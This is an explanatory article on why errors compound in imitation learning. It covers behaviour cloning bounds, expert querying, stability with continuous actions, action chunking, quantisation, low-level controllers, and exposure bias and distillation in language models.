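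Two of the tasks do not become harder as they get longer. As T rose from 50 to 500, the scaled gap stayed about the same in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to keep walking, and shrank slightly in Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots down enemies. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer demonstrations help because they contain more state-action pairs.

These results show that quadratic growth is not universal, but the curves would also be flat if mistakes had little effect in these tasks. The theorem also does not strictly cover Walker2d, because the actions are continuous and the expert always took the mean action of its Gaussian policy. The supports therefore don't overlap, so the Hellinger distance is at its maximum and the bound is trivial.

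For text generation, a small GPT-2-style transformer learned to complete sequences of three kinds of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order. The completion had to be exactly T symbols long and scored 1 if it was valid and 0 if not. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap grew with T. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences need a more complex policy. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, and the logarithm of this product rose with T. It rose much less in a simple driving game, where the gap also grew only slightly. This explanation fits the theorem, in which ln|Π| may depend on T. It also means that nobody can use the theorem to predict how the gap will grow on a new task without first estimating how complex a policy the task needs.

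Foster and colleagues also checked whether the Hellinger distance tracks performance during training. On Walker2d with T = 500 and 500 demonstrations, versions of the policy with a lower estimated distance earned more reward. Held-out log loss tracked reward about as well, but held-out squared error tracked it less well, because some versions with nearly the same error earned quite different rewards.

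### When querying the expert provably helps

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) summarises the theory for a single learner by saying that querying the expert does not help in the worst case, but knowing the dynamics or being able to sample from them does. Several results show that querying does help once the assumptions change about how to count the expert's work and what the learner has to represent.

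Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead of demonstrations. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner drives a whole run but the expert labels only one randomly chosen state from it. With N labels, the cost gap for a deterministic expert in Π is at most of order

u × T × ln|Π|/N.

The same number of labels would make up only N/T full demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is of order T² ln|Π|/N. If a queried label costs C times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as C is well below T/u. Labels within a demonstration can be redundant. In the two-state task above, the vehicle never leaves its starting state, so all T labels are for that state and one would have been enough.

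Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated locomotion tasks with T = 1,000. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks, although the gains were smaller on the easier ones, Ant and Hopper. A factor of two is far below the advantage T/u suggests when mistakes are easy to correct. The cloning bound allows for demonstrations in which each state adds almost no information beyond the others, but in locomotion each state probably adds a good deal.

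Querying can also help a learner that explores deliberately. Foster and colleagues add a third state to their two-state task, in which the expert's action reveals which of two rules it follows. The expert never visits this state on its own, so no demonstration includes that action, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. A learner that deliberately visits the state and queries the expert can copy it perfectly after a few runs.

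In another of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger only needs to learn the correction. The task has just two steps, so DAgger's advantage does not come from a long horizon.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for learners that can represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total cost of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If an expert passes trees on the left or right in an intricate pattern, but both sides are equally good, the value function need not encode the pattern. The number of queries their algorithm, OVI, needs depends on the complexity of the value functions and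 grows polynomially with T. They prove that no method can match this in general from demonstrations alone.

The largest advantage arises when the recorded expert is a noisy version of the one the learner should match. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a reply to Foster and colleagues, the expert takes a random action with probability η at each step, and the learner aims to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. Even if the learner knows η and the distribution of the random actions, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow as (1−η)^(−T). This can happen when a demonstration never shows the right path again after one wrong action, because very few long demonstrations still follow that path at the end.

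If the learner drives and the expert only labels the states, a wrong label does not move the vehicle. The learner can stay on the right path and collect many labels for the same situation, so the noise averages out. The number of runs needed by the paper's algorithm, NAIL, grows only polynomially with T. A variant works when the noise is unknown, provided that the underlying expert is deterministic and the noise is not too strong and is spread over many actions.

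The paper tests this with a small language model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out the intermediate steps. Each symbol from the expert was corrupted with probability 0.2, and after the first error all later symbols were corrupted too. Versions of NAIL trained by gradient descent reached perfect accuracy. Plain cloning learned nothing useful, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Standard methods that query the expert on outputs sampled at random from the learner also failed. NAIL instead has the learner always write its most probable symbol, which keeps more of its attempts on the correct path. With a clean expert, most of the methods worked, and plain cloning learned fastest.

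## What happens when actions are continuous?

The linear bound for discrete actions suits a learner that usually takes exactly the expert's action, but a learner that outputs a steering angle or a joint torque almost never does. Even a small deviation counts as a wrong action, so ε is close to 1 and T²ε is far above the largest possible cost.

Collecting more data does not lower this ε. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the expert's action is a function of it with a slope of at most 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action. But between the recorded points a range of actions remains possible, and the learner has no chance of choosing exactly the right one, so its expected rate of wrong actions is 1 no matter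 how large n is. For the same reason, Foster and colleagues' bound is trivial here and the KL divergence is infinite.

The size of the errors is a more useful measure, but a small error in an action can have a large effect later.

### How a small deviation grows

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that the road slopes away on both sides, so that

x_{t+1} = 1.1 x_t + u_t,

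where u is the steering action. Without steering, any distance from the centre grows by 10% per step. The expert starts at the centre and stays there, so every recorded state is 0 and every recorded action is 0. The learner plays u = δ − kx, where δ is a small constant error and k is the strength of its correction when it is off-centre. Its deviation e from the expert then follows the recursion

e_{t+1} = L × e_t + δ, with L = 1.1 − k.

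The deviation is δ after one step and δ + Lδ after two. After T steps it is

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = δ × (L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Tδ if L = 1. The table uses δ = 0.001.

| Correction k | L | Deviation after 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 138 | 1.9 million |

All three learners are wrong by exactly 0.001 on the expert's states. They differ only in k, their response to positions that nobody recorded.

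The cost per step is at most 1, so the cost gap cannot keep growing exponentially. If the cost of a step equals the deviation up to that limit, the learner with L = 1.1 incurs the full cost of 1 at every step from about step 49. Making δ ten times smaller delays this by only 24 steps, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. With discrete actions, a tenfold reduction in the error rate helps far more under the T²ε bound, allowing a task about three times as long for the same bound.

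In a real system, L varies with the position and the direction of the deviation. The formula is still an upper bound if no step multiplies the deviation by more than L or adds more than δ.

### Stability

Control theorists use the word stable for systems in which disturbances fade. The definition that Simchowitz and colleagues use compares two runs of the same system, with different starting states and different actions. The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants B ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, after t steps,

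difference in state ≤ B × (λ^t × initial difference + Σ λ^(t−k) × difference in action at step k).

The effect of each action difference therefore shrinks by a factor of λ at each step. If every action differs by δ, the states never differ by more than Bδ/(1−λ). With B = 1, λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, that limit is 0.01, as in the first row of the table.

The dynamics are open-loop stable if the inequality holds for sequences of actions fixed in advance. A policy makes the system closed-loop stable if the inequality holds when the policy reacts to the state and the action differences are added to the actions it chooses. The sloping road is unstable in open loop, but an expert that steers back towards the centre can make it stable in closed loop.

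Errors compound only mildly if the learner makes the system closed-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, if the cost also does not change abruptly with the state or the action, the cost gap is at most a constant times the learner's total action error on the expert's states, where the constant does not grow with T. But an engineer who has only demonstrations cannot check that the learner's closed loop is stable, since it may be unstable even when the expert's is stable.

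### Exponential error in a stable system

One might hope that open-loop stability would be enough, since the system then recovers from any disturbance if left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it isn't. They construct a family of tasks in which the dynamics are stable with and without the expert, and both the dynamics and the deterministic expert are smooth. Let E_n be the order of action error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's states from n demonstrations. For any algorithm that returns smooth deterministic policies, some task in the family gives

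cost gap ≥ c × 1.05^T × E_n,

up to a ceiling that is lower for policies with steeper slopes or sharper bends. Here c is a constant. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result does not depend on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that infer the expert's goals, unless they interact with the environment. Telling the learner the cost function does not help either.

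For example, suppose a one-dimensional deviation follows x_{t+1} = ±1.1 x_t + u_t, and the learner does not know the sign. The expert knows it and would cancel any deviation at once, but the expert stays at 0, so its demonstrations contain no corrections. Near 0, any smooth deterministic learner acts approximately like u = kx for some number k. Its deviation is then multiplied at each step by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. These factors differ by 2.2, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1 or more.

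This system is unstable when left alone. To get the same effect from stable dynamics, Simchowitz and colleagues use two systems with two coordinates, x and y, and two actions, u and v. With one choice of their parameters, the systems are:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.75x |
| System 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v | 0.875x − 0.75y | 0 |

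Each expert brings its own system to rest in one step. Without any actions, both systems still come to rest, but more slowly. In system 1, a positive x produces a negative y, which then reduces x.

The demonstrations near the resting point all start with x = 0, where both experts play u = −0.75y and v = 0, so they look identical in the two systems. A learner that copies them must also play −0.75y, which cancels the effect of y that kept system 1 stable. The learner then has to correct x with some action ax, and x is multiplied by 1.5 + a in system 1 or by a − 0.875 in system 2. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more.

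The first error comes from a second group of demonstrations, which start in a different region. There, the expert's action follows a curved function that no learner can recover exactly from finite data. After one step, the expert lands on the resting point, but the learner lands slightly to one side of it in x, and the deviation grows from there.

If the learner knew the dynamics, it could choose a policy that stabilises them. Doing nothing would also be stable, but it would fail to match the expert. In simulations on a task of this kind, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions eventually did better than every learned policy they tested, because the errors from random actions did not accumulate. As an ordinary cloned policy trained, its validation loss fell while its error when it was run rose.

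### Which policies and data escape

The exponential bound applies to policies that react only to the current state, have a mean action that varies smoothly with the state, and add either no noise or noise with the same distribution in every state. A Gaussian policy with a smooth mean and fixed variance is one example. Dropping any one of these restrictions is enough to avoid the bound in this particular construction, as the one-dimensional example with the unknown sign illustrates.

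A policy with memory can work out the sign from the effect of its first action and then cancel the deviation. It can also skip this step by alternating between the actions −1.1x and +1.1x, since one of the two brings x to 0.

A policy that picks between −1.1x and +1.1x at random does nearly as well. Each step has a 50% chance of bringing the deviation to 0, and otherwise multiplies it by 2.2. Starting from 0.001, the deviation after eight steps is 0.55 with probability 1/256 and 0 otherwise. If the cost per step is at most 1, the expected cost of a step never exceeds about 0.002. The theorem does not apply to this policy because the size of its randomness depends on the state. For a broad class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the error grows exponentially only up to a lower limit.

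The third escape is to use a policy that isn't smooth. A deterministic policy can alternate between the two actions in bands that get narrower towards 0, so the deviation soon falls into a band where the policy takes the right action.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the dynamics may be unstable in open loop and the state has enough dimensions (of order ln T), the error of any learner can double at every step, up to a ceiling. This holds even for policies with memory, randomness and sharp switches, because the demonstrations do not contain the information needed to avoid it.

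Different demonstrations can limit how fast the error grows. If the expert stabilises the system and the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction at each step, the recordings include its responses to deviations. The error of ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth deterministic policy then grows only polynomially with T, provided the policy's error on the expert's states is small enough.

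### Small fluctuations in training

The feedback between policy and environment also amplifies differences between versions of the same policy. Suppose two saved versions of a policy both have δ = 0.001 on the expert's states, but a few more training steps have changed L from 0.95 to 1.05. After 100 steps in the environment, the first version is 0.02 from the expert and the second is 2.6 away.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network on small random batches of data, so its parameters fluctuate slightly throughout training, and these fluctuations can cause large swings in a cloned policy's performance. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude from this work that the feedback loop between an imperfect policy and its environment can cause the difficulty even when the environment itself is stable.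 They also conclude that the choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, can affect how well the policy performs once deployed.

### Playing several actions without looking

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions, or chunk, and execute some or all of it before using a new camera image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can prevent errors from compounding if the dynamics are open-loop stable, even though the robot cannot correct an error in the middle of a chunk.

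In a stable system, the harm comes from the learner's own reactions to its deviations. Suppose each reaction can make a deviation up to five times as large, while the dynamics shrink it by 10% per step. A policy that reacts at every step could multiply the deviation by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 per step. If it instead plays a chunk of 16 actions between reactions, the factor over the chunk is at most 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93, so the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next. If a reaction could make a deviation ten times as large, the chunk would need at least 22 actions. The necessary chunk length therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amplification factor.

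The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true dynamics are open-loop stable.
- The policies' outputs change at a limited rate as the state changes.
- Each learned chunk is the sequence that some policy would produce in some model of the dynamics, and that policy makes that model stable.

The model in the third assumption need not resemble the real environment. Zhang and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, with each step capped at 1. For long enough chunks, they prove that

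total error in use ≤ constant × total squared action error on the expert's runs,

where the constant does not depend on T. The third assumption is the hardest to verify for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could enforce it during training, or that some network designs may satisfy it without being told to.

A policy that predicts a chunk of 16 actions but plays only the first still reacts at every step, so the exponential lower bound still applies to it. To separate the effect of predicting more actions from that of playing more, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to predict chunks of various lengths on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Their expert was a deterministic network with access to the full state, so hidden information or inconsistent human behaviour could not explain any benefit. Playing slightly more actions per chunk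 raised the success rate sharply, whereas the number of actions predicted had only a modest effect.

The policies on this task command positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. That controller stabilizes the system that the policy commands. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lacks this kind of stability, and chunking performed very badly on it.

### Adding noise to unstable systems

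Where the dynamics are unstable, changing the policy alone cannot rule out exponential error, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions, as DART does, but only in some of the demonstrations. The noise has a fixed size and is equally likely to point in any direction, and the engineer collects all the data before training starts.

On the sloping road, noise would let the learner estimate k, the strength of the expert's correction. If noise moves the vehicle by about σ and the learner's actions are wrong by about η in those positions, the learner's estimate of k can be wrong by roughly η/σ. If the expert has L = 0.9, the learner's L reaches 1 when it is too high by 0.1. To stay within that margin, the learner needs η below about 0.01 when σ = 0.1, and below about 0.001 when σ = 0.01. Larger noise therefore makes a stabilising policy easier to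 learn.

The same reasoning works in many dimensions, and the demonstrations don't have to explore all of them. A learner's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so the noisy demonstrations spread out most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, which gives the learner the most examples where it needs them.

For the theorem, half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean. The expert must make the system closed-loop stable, and the expert, the learner and the dynamics must all be smooth. Then, up to constants that depend on the system,

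total error in use ≤ (T/σ²) × total squared action error on the mixed demonstrations,

provided that σ is below a limit set by the smoothness. Since σ can stay at a fixed size as the learner improves, the growth with T is linear at worst. Under mild further conditions on how often large errors occur, Zhang and colleagues show that T and σ multiply only the square of the learner's error. With enough data, their influence then disappears.

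The clean half of the demonstrations matters because noisy runs in many dimensions almost never pass close to the expert's exact path. Two smooth policies can differ by an amount of order σ² on that path and still look the same in the noisy data. With noisy demonstrations alone, a squared error of order σ⁴ would therefore remain in the worst case, even with a great many demonstrations. Keeping that error small would require very little noise, which would remove most of the benefit of adding it.

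On HalfCheetah and the walking robot Humanoid, this procedure performed about as well as DAgger and DART. The size of the noise mattered, as it had for Laskey and colleagues, and more noise helped up to a point. On HalfCheetah, with disturbances of about 0.4 on controls that range from −1 to 1, training on the intended actions still improved performance, while training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic. The share of clean demonstrations hardly mattered once there were enough noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be undesirable for tasks that require great dexterity.

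### Does chunking help because it limits compounding?

Apart from its effect on stability, playing chunks can help because human demonstrations are non-Markovian, meaning that a person's next action depends on more than the current state. People pause and follow plans that a single camera image does not reveal. A policy that receives only the last two images may switch between plans with each new observation, and playing a chunk keeps it on one plan for longer.

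In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested which explanation matters more. They trained policies that saw two images and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number on all four simulated tasks. With an expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, executing one action at a time was best or nearly best. In the furniture-assembly task, giving that expert hidden plans and pauses restored the advantage of executing several actions at a time.

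They then reduced compounding directly in the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden plans, playing four actions at a time worked best, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared. Human-gated corrections shifted the best chunk length only slightly for this expert, and not noticeably for the one with hidden plans. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the tool-hanging result came from a small dataset, or from an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only such an expert's successful runs can make the data look non-Markovian even when the expert is Markovian.

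Longer memory offers a more direct test. With 16 or 20 past images instead of two, policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when they played only one or two actions at a time. On two real tasks, seeing eight images also moved the best result from eight actions at a time to two:

| Task | Best result with 2 images | Best result with 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Tip a single pill out of a bottle | 75%, playing 8 actions | 90%, playing 2 actions |
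| Slide a slip of paper into a small bag | 80%, playing 8 actions | 85%, playing 2 actions |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the improvements in success are uncertain, but the shift towards shorter chunks matches the simulations.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) reached a related conclusion in the same month by comparing chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policies did as well as chunking or better. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so chunking's success on these tasks cannot come from making fewer decisions.

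A delay can help because people don't react only to the current image. In the human data, the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the image 10 steps earlier. If they had reacted only to the current image, it would have been at least as informative as any older one. Lazzati and colleagues still find that chunking reduces compounding, but they attribute this to acting on older observations. In some settings, they find that chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict each action from images of many different ages, so it behaves like an average over several models. Running the policy with a randomly chosen delay at each step matched ordinary chunking on every task they tried.

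These experiments suggest that compounding error is a secondary reason for chunking when the policy learns from a few hundred human demonstrations. It can still be the main reason when data are scarce. The experiments that varied compounding directly used a single simulated task, so its importance may differ in other settings.

### Rounding actions to a grid

Many models that control robots are built like language models and choose each action from a finite list. Engineers therefore quantise the actions, replacing each with the nearest entry in the list. A learner can then match the expert's rounded action exactly, and log loss works again. But the robot executes rounded actions, and more data does not remove the rounding error.

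Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out how the two errors combine. Let ε_q be the rounding error and |Π|, as before, the number of policies in the learner's class. Suppose that the system is stable under the expert and that the learner's action probabilities change gradually with the state. For an expert that acts at random, the cost gap is then at most of order

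T × √(ln|Π|/n) + T² × ε_q.

The first term also appears in the work of Foster and colleagues, and the second grows quadratically with T rather than exponentially. If 256 equal bins cover a control that ranges from −1 to 1, ε_q is about 0.004. Over 100 steps, T²ε_q is then about 39, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is weak unless the bins are finer.

The rounding method also matters. Equal bins always round similar actions to similar values. A learned quantiser, which chooses its values to fit the recorded actions, may round two nearly identical actions to very different values if such cases are rare in the data. Cao and Xie construct a stable task with a well-behaved expert in which such a quantiser has a tiny average error on the expert's runs. The cost gap is still of order T, even with unlimited demonstrations, because a small deviation takes the robot to states where the rounding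 is poor. They therefore recommend bins, especially for deterministic experts.

Cao and Xie also propose a way to reduce the rounding term from T²ε_q to Tε_q, which matches their lower bound. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, runs its policy inside the model, and then plays the resulting actions in the real environment without feedback, as a single chunk as long as the task. The method requires a stable system and an accurate learned model. Learning such a model can be hard for long tasks, so they suggest using the method over shorter stretches.

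### The controller under the policy

When a policy outputs target positions, a low-level controller, usually a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, drives the motors. The controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring with stiffness K_p and resists motion like a damper with strength K_d. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested how these two gains affect learning. They recorded simulated demonstrations as motor torques and converted them into position targets for each pair of gains, so that the robot's movements stayed almost the same and only the action labels changed. Behaviour cloning succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping. The tracking behaviour in several large robot datasets, including DROID, suggests that their controllers are stiff.

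Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, gives a theory for this result. Let e be a joint's position error, m its mass and ξ the error in the policy's commanded position. Near the expert's path,

m × acceleration of e = −K_p × e − K_d × velocity of e + K_p × ξ.

The stiffness appears twice, because a stiff spring corrects deviations strongly but also follows wrong commands strongly. If the command errors are independent from moment to moment with intensity σ², the position error settles at a variance of

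σ² × K_p / (2K_d).

Low stiffness makes the expert's commands harder to predict, so σ² rises. But if a softer controller doubles σ² and cuts K_p/K_d to a quarter, the variance of the position error still halves. Seo proves a bound on failure probability that likewise depends on the product of prediction error and amplification. Choosing gains by validation loss alone can therefore select the worse controller, and Bronars and colleagues found higher success at settings with higher validation loss.

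This theory covers errors that fluctuate around zero. If ξ is constant, the joint comes to rest where K_p × e = K_p × ξ, so the position error equals the command error whatever the gains are. Soft, well-damped controllers filter out jitter in a policy's commands, but they don't reduce a consistent error, such as always aiming one centimetre too far left.

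## Do errors compound in the same way when a language model writes text?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat this as a special case of imitation learning. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so next-token training with log loss is behaviour cloning. During training the model continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike any in the training text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the same as covariate shift in driving.

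Text differs from driving in ways that affect how much harm a mistake does. The environment only appends the chosen token to the text, so engineers know the dynamics exactly and need only computing time to let the learner act as often as they like. But a wrong token stays in the text. A vehicle that gets back onto the road is in the same state as one that never left it, whereas a model that has written a false statement can only add a correction. The model recovers if the rest of the text is right despite the mistake.

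Two language models also have overlapping supports, because each ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero. The KL divergence between them is therefore normally finite in both directions.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that models which write in this way have a built-in limit. He assumed that each token has probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability (1−ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000.

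The same formula gives the probability that the learner who never returns from the ditch is still on the road. The exponential decay in the chance of a run without mistakes therefore describes the same behaviour as the T²ε bound, which limits the total cost of runs with mistakes. LeCun's ε is harder to measure than the driver's because most questions have many correct wordings. A token that differs from the expert's is often harmless, and we can't tell from the log loss which differences matter.

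Even if all its premises hold, the argument sets no fixed limit on length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length at which the chance of success falls to s:

T = ln s / ln(1−ε).

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% the length is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues use this to interpret a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measured software tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length at which the best models succeed half the time was doubling every seven months. Under LeCun's premises, the error rate per step would have to halve every seven months to produce this trend.

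As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a run contains 100,000 tokens and any wrong token is fatal, the agent has an even chance of success only if ε is about seven in a million. Either fatal tokens have become that rare or the agents recover from many of their mistakes, but we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

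Theory also gives a reason to doubt that ε stays fixed as texts get longer. When the learner can represent the expert and uses the same rule at every step, Foster and colleagues' bound on the Hellinger distance does not contain T. Rohatgi and colleagues state that if the quality of a whole text is a number between 0 and 1, the learner's expected quality falls short of the expert's by at most the square root of D². With 1,000 candidate policies, a million training texts and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.0045 at any length. However, longer texts may need a more complex policy, as Foster and colleagues found with brackets, and the bound then gets worse.

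### Testing the premises

LeCun's formula assumes independent errors, a constant error rate and no recovery. Independence matters because clustered errors spoil fewer answers. Suppose answers are 1,000 tokens long and average one error each. If the errors are independent, 37% of answers have no errors, compared with 90% if all the errors fall in one answer out of ten.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two premises with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce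 that result.

Part of the drop may come from the task itself, since the first turn adds a number to zero and later turns need real addition. Sinha and colleagues looked for other causes by inserting artificial histories into the conversation and varying the share of wrong totals in them. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of errors makes further errors more likely. Larger models were no less prone to it.

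So errors are not independent, and their rate isn't constant. They compound as they do in driving, because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. But self-conditioning only affects how much goes wrong after the first mistake. It cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run contains no mistakes to condition on.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, known as thinking models, did not show the effect and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. This result fits poorly with LeCun's formula, because a thinking model writes many more tokens for each answer. If every token carried the same risk of ruining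 the answer, thinking models should have done worse.

The last premise, that there is no recovery, affects the prediction most. Suppose that a text goes off course with probability 0.001 at each token, and that once it is off course, each further token has a 5% chance of putting it right. The probability that it is off course at any given point then never exceeds

ε/(ε + 0.05) = 0.001/0.051,

or about 2%, however long the text is. Without recovery, a text of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly end off course. The experiment with running totals does not measure a recovery rate directly, but the thinking models' indifference to earlier mistakes suggests that training can make mistakes much less lasting.

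### Excess accumulated error

If a second language model serves as the expert, one can measure exposure bias directly, because the expert's probabilities are available for any text. Work of this kind is called distillation, and it usually refers to the expert as the teacher and to the learner as the student. The standard measure comes from a 2022 paper by Arora and colleagues, *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, use a version that Gu and colleagues modified in 2024. It compares two sums over the first l tokens:

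R(l) = Σ E[ KL( π*(·|s_t) ‖ π̂(·|s_t) ) ], with s_t from the learner's text,

E(l) = Σ E[ KL( π*(·|s_t) ‖ π̂(·|s_t) ) ], with s_t from the expert's text.

The excess accumulated error is the difference as a percentage of the second sum:

excess(l) = 100% × (R(l) − E(l)) / E(l).

By the chain rule, E(l) is the forward KL for the first l tokens. R(l) uses the forward KL in each state but takes the states from the learner's text, so it is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between whole texts. An excess of zero means the learner matches the expert as well on the learner's text as on the expert's.

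In the road example, the learner swerves with probability 0.01 and returns from the ditch with probability 0.01, while the expert swerves once in a thousand steps. E is 1.13 nats over 100 steps and R is about 130, so the excess is roughly 11,500%. If the same learner returned as reliably as the expert, the excess would be about −1%.

Language models are much closer to the second learner. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the excess for small models that answer questions about images, using 1,000 examples whose reference answers were longer than 100 tokens. For ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at about 30%. If R(l) grew with the square of the length while E(l) grew in proportion to it, the excess would keep rising. A steady 30% means that divergence builds up 1.3 times as fast on the learner's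 own text, but still linearly.

Chen and colleagues then reduced the excess to between −10% and 10% with a method that resembles DART. At each position in a reference answer, the method samples four next tokens from the learner and trains the learner to match the expert's probabilities for the token after each of them. The learner thus trains on contexts one token away from the reference answer. This part of their method raised the average score on six benchmarks from 64.3 to 66.4 and took 1.4 times as long as ordinary distillation. Training on complete answers generated by the learner took 2.7 times as long and, in their tests, scored lower than ordinary distillation.

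Dhakal and colleagues also reduced exposure bias without using any text from the learner, by training it to match the expert's intermediate layers as well as its output. Their smallest learner, with 120 million parameters, averaged 21.1 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 17.2 for ordinary distillation and 21.3 for the best method that trains on the learner's own text.

The excess is a ratio, so it can make a worse model look better. A learner with E = 1 and R = 1.3 has an excess of 30%, while one with E = 2 and R = 2.2 has an excess of only 10%, even though it is further from the expert on both kinds of text. The measure also treats the expert's probabilities as correct everywhere, including after a mistake the expert would be unlikely to make.

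### When the learner cannot match the expert

Small models cannot reproduce everything a large one does, and no model reproduces all the people who wrote its training text. In this misspecified case, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one available. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(P^π̂, P^π*) ≤ C × (the smallest D² of any policy in Π) + an error that vanishes with more data.

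The approximation factor C is 1 if training, given enough data, finds the best available policy. For log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C can be of order T, even when no policy gives any token an extremely low probability. Without that restriction, C can be infinite.

A choice between two imperfect policies shows where the factor comes from. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each of the expert's tokens only 37% of the probability that the expert does. That costs 1 nat per token. Policy B is very slightly wrong at every token of every text, with a KL of 0.00009 nats each time. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the comparison is:

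| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Squared Hellinger distance D² | 0.0002 | 0.045 |
| Largest possible loss of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |

B has the lower log loss because its forward KL is lower, although its D² is about 220 times A's. For texts of 100 tokens, B's D² would be about 22 times A's. This ratio grows in proportion to T because A's rare failure adds 1 nat to the log loss for every token, while D² counts a failed text only once, however long it is.

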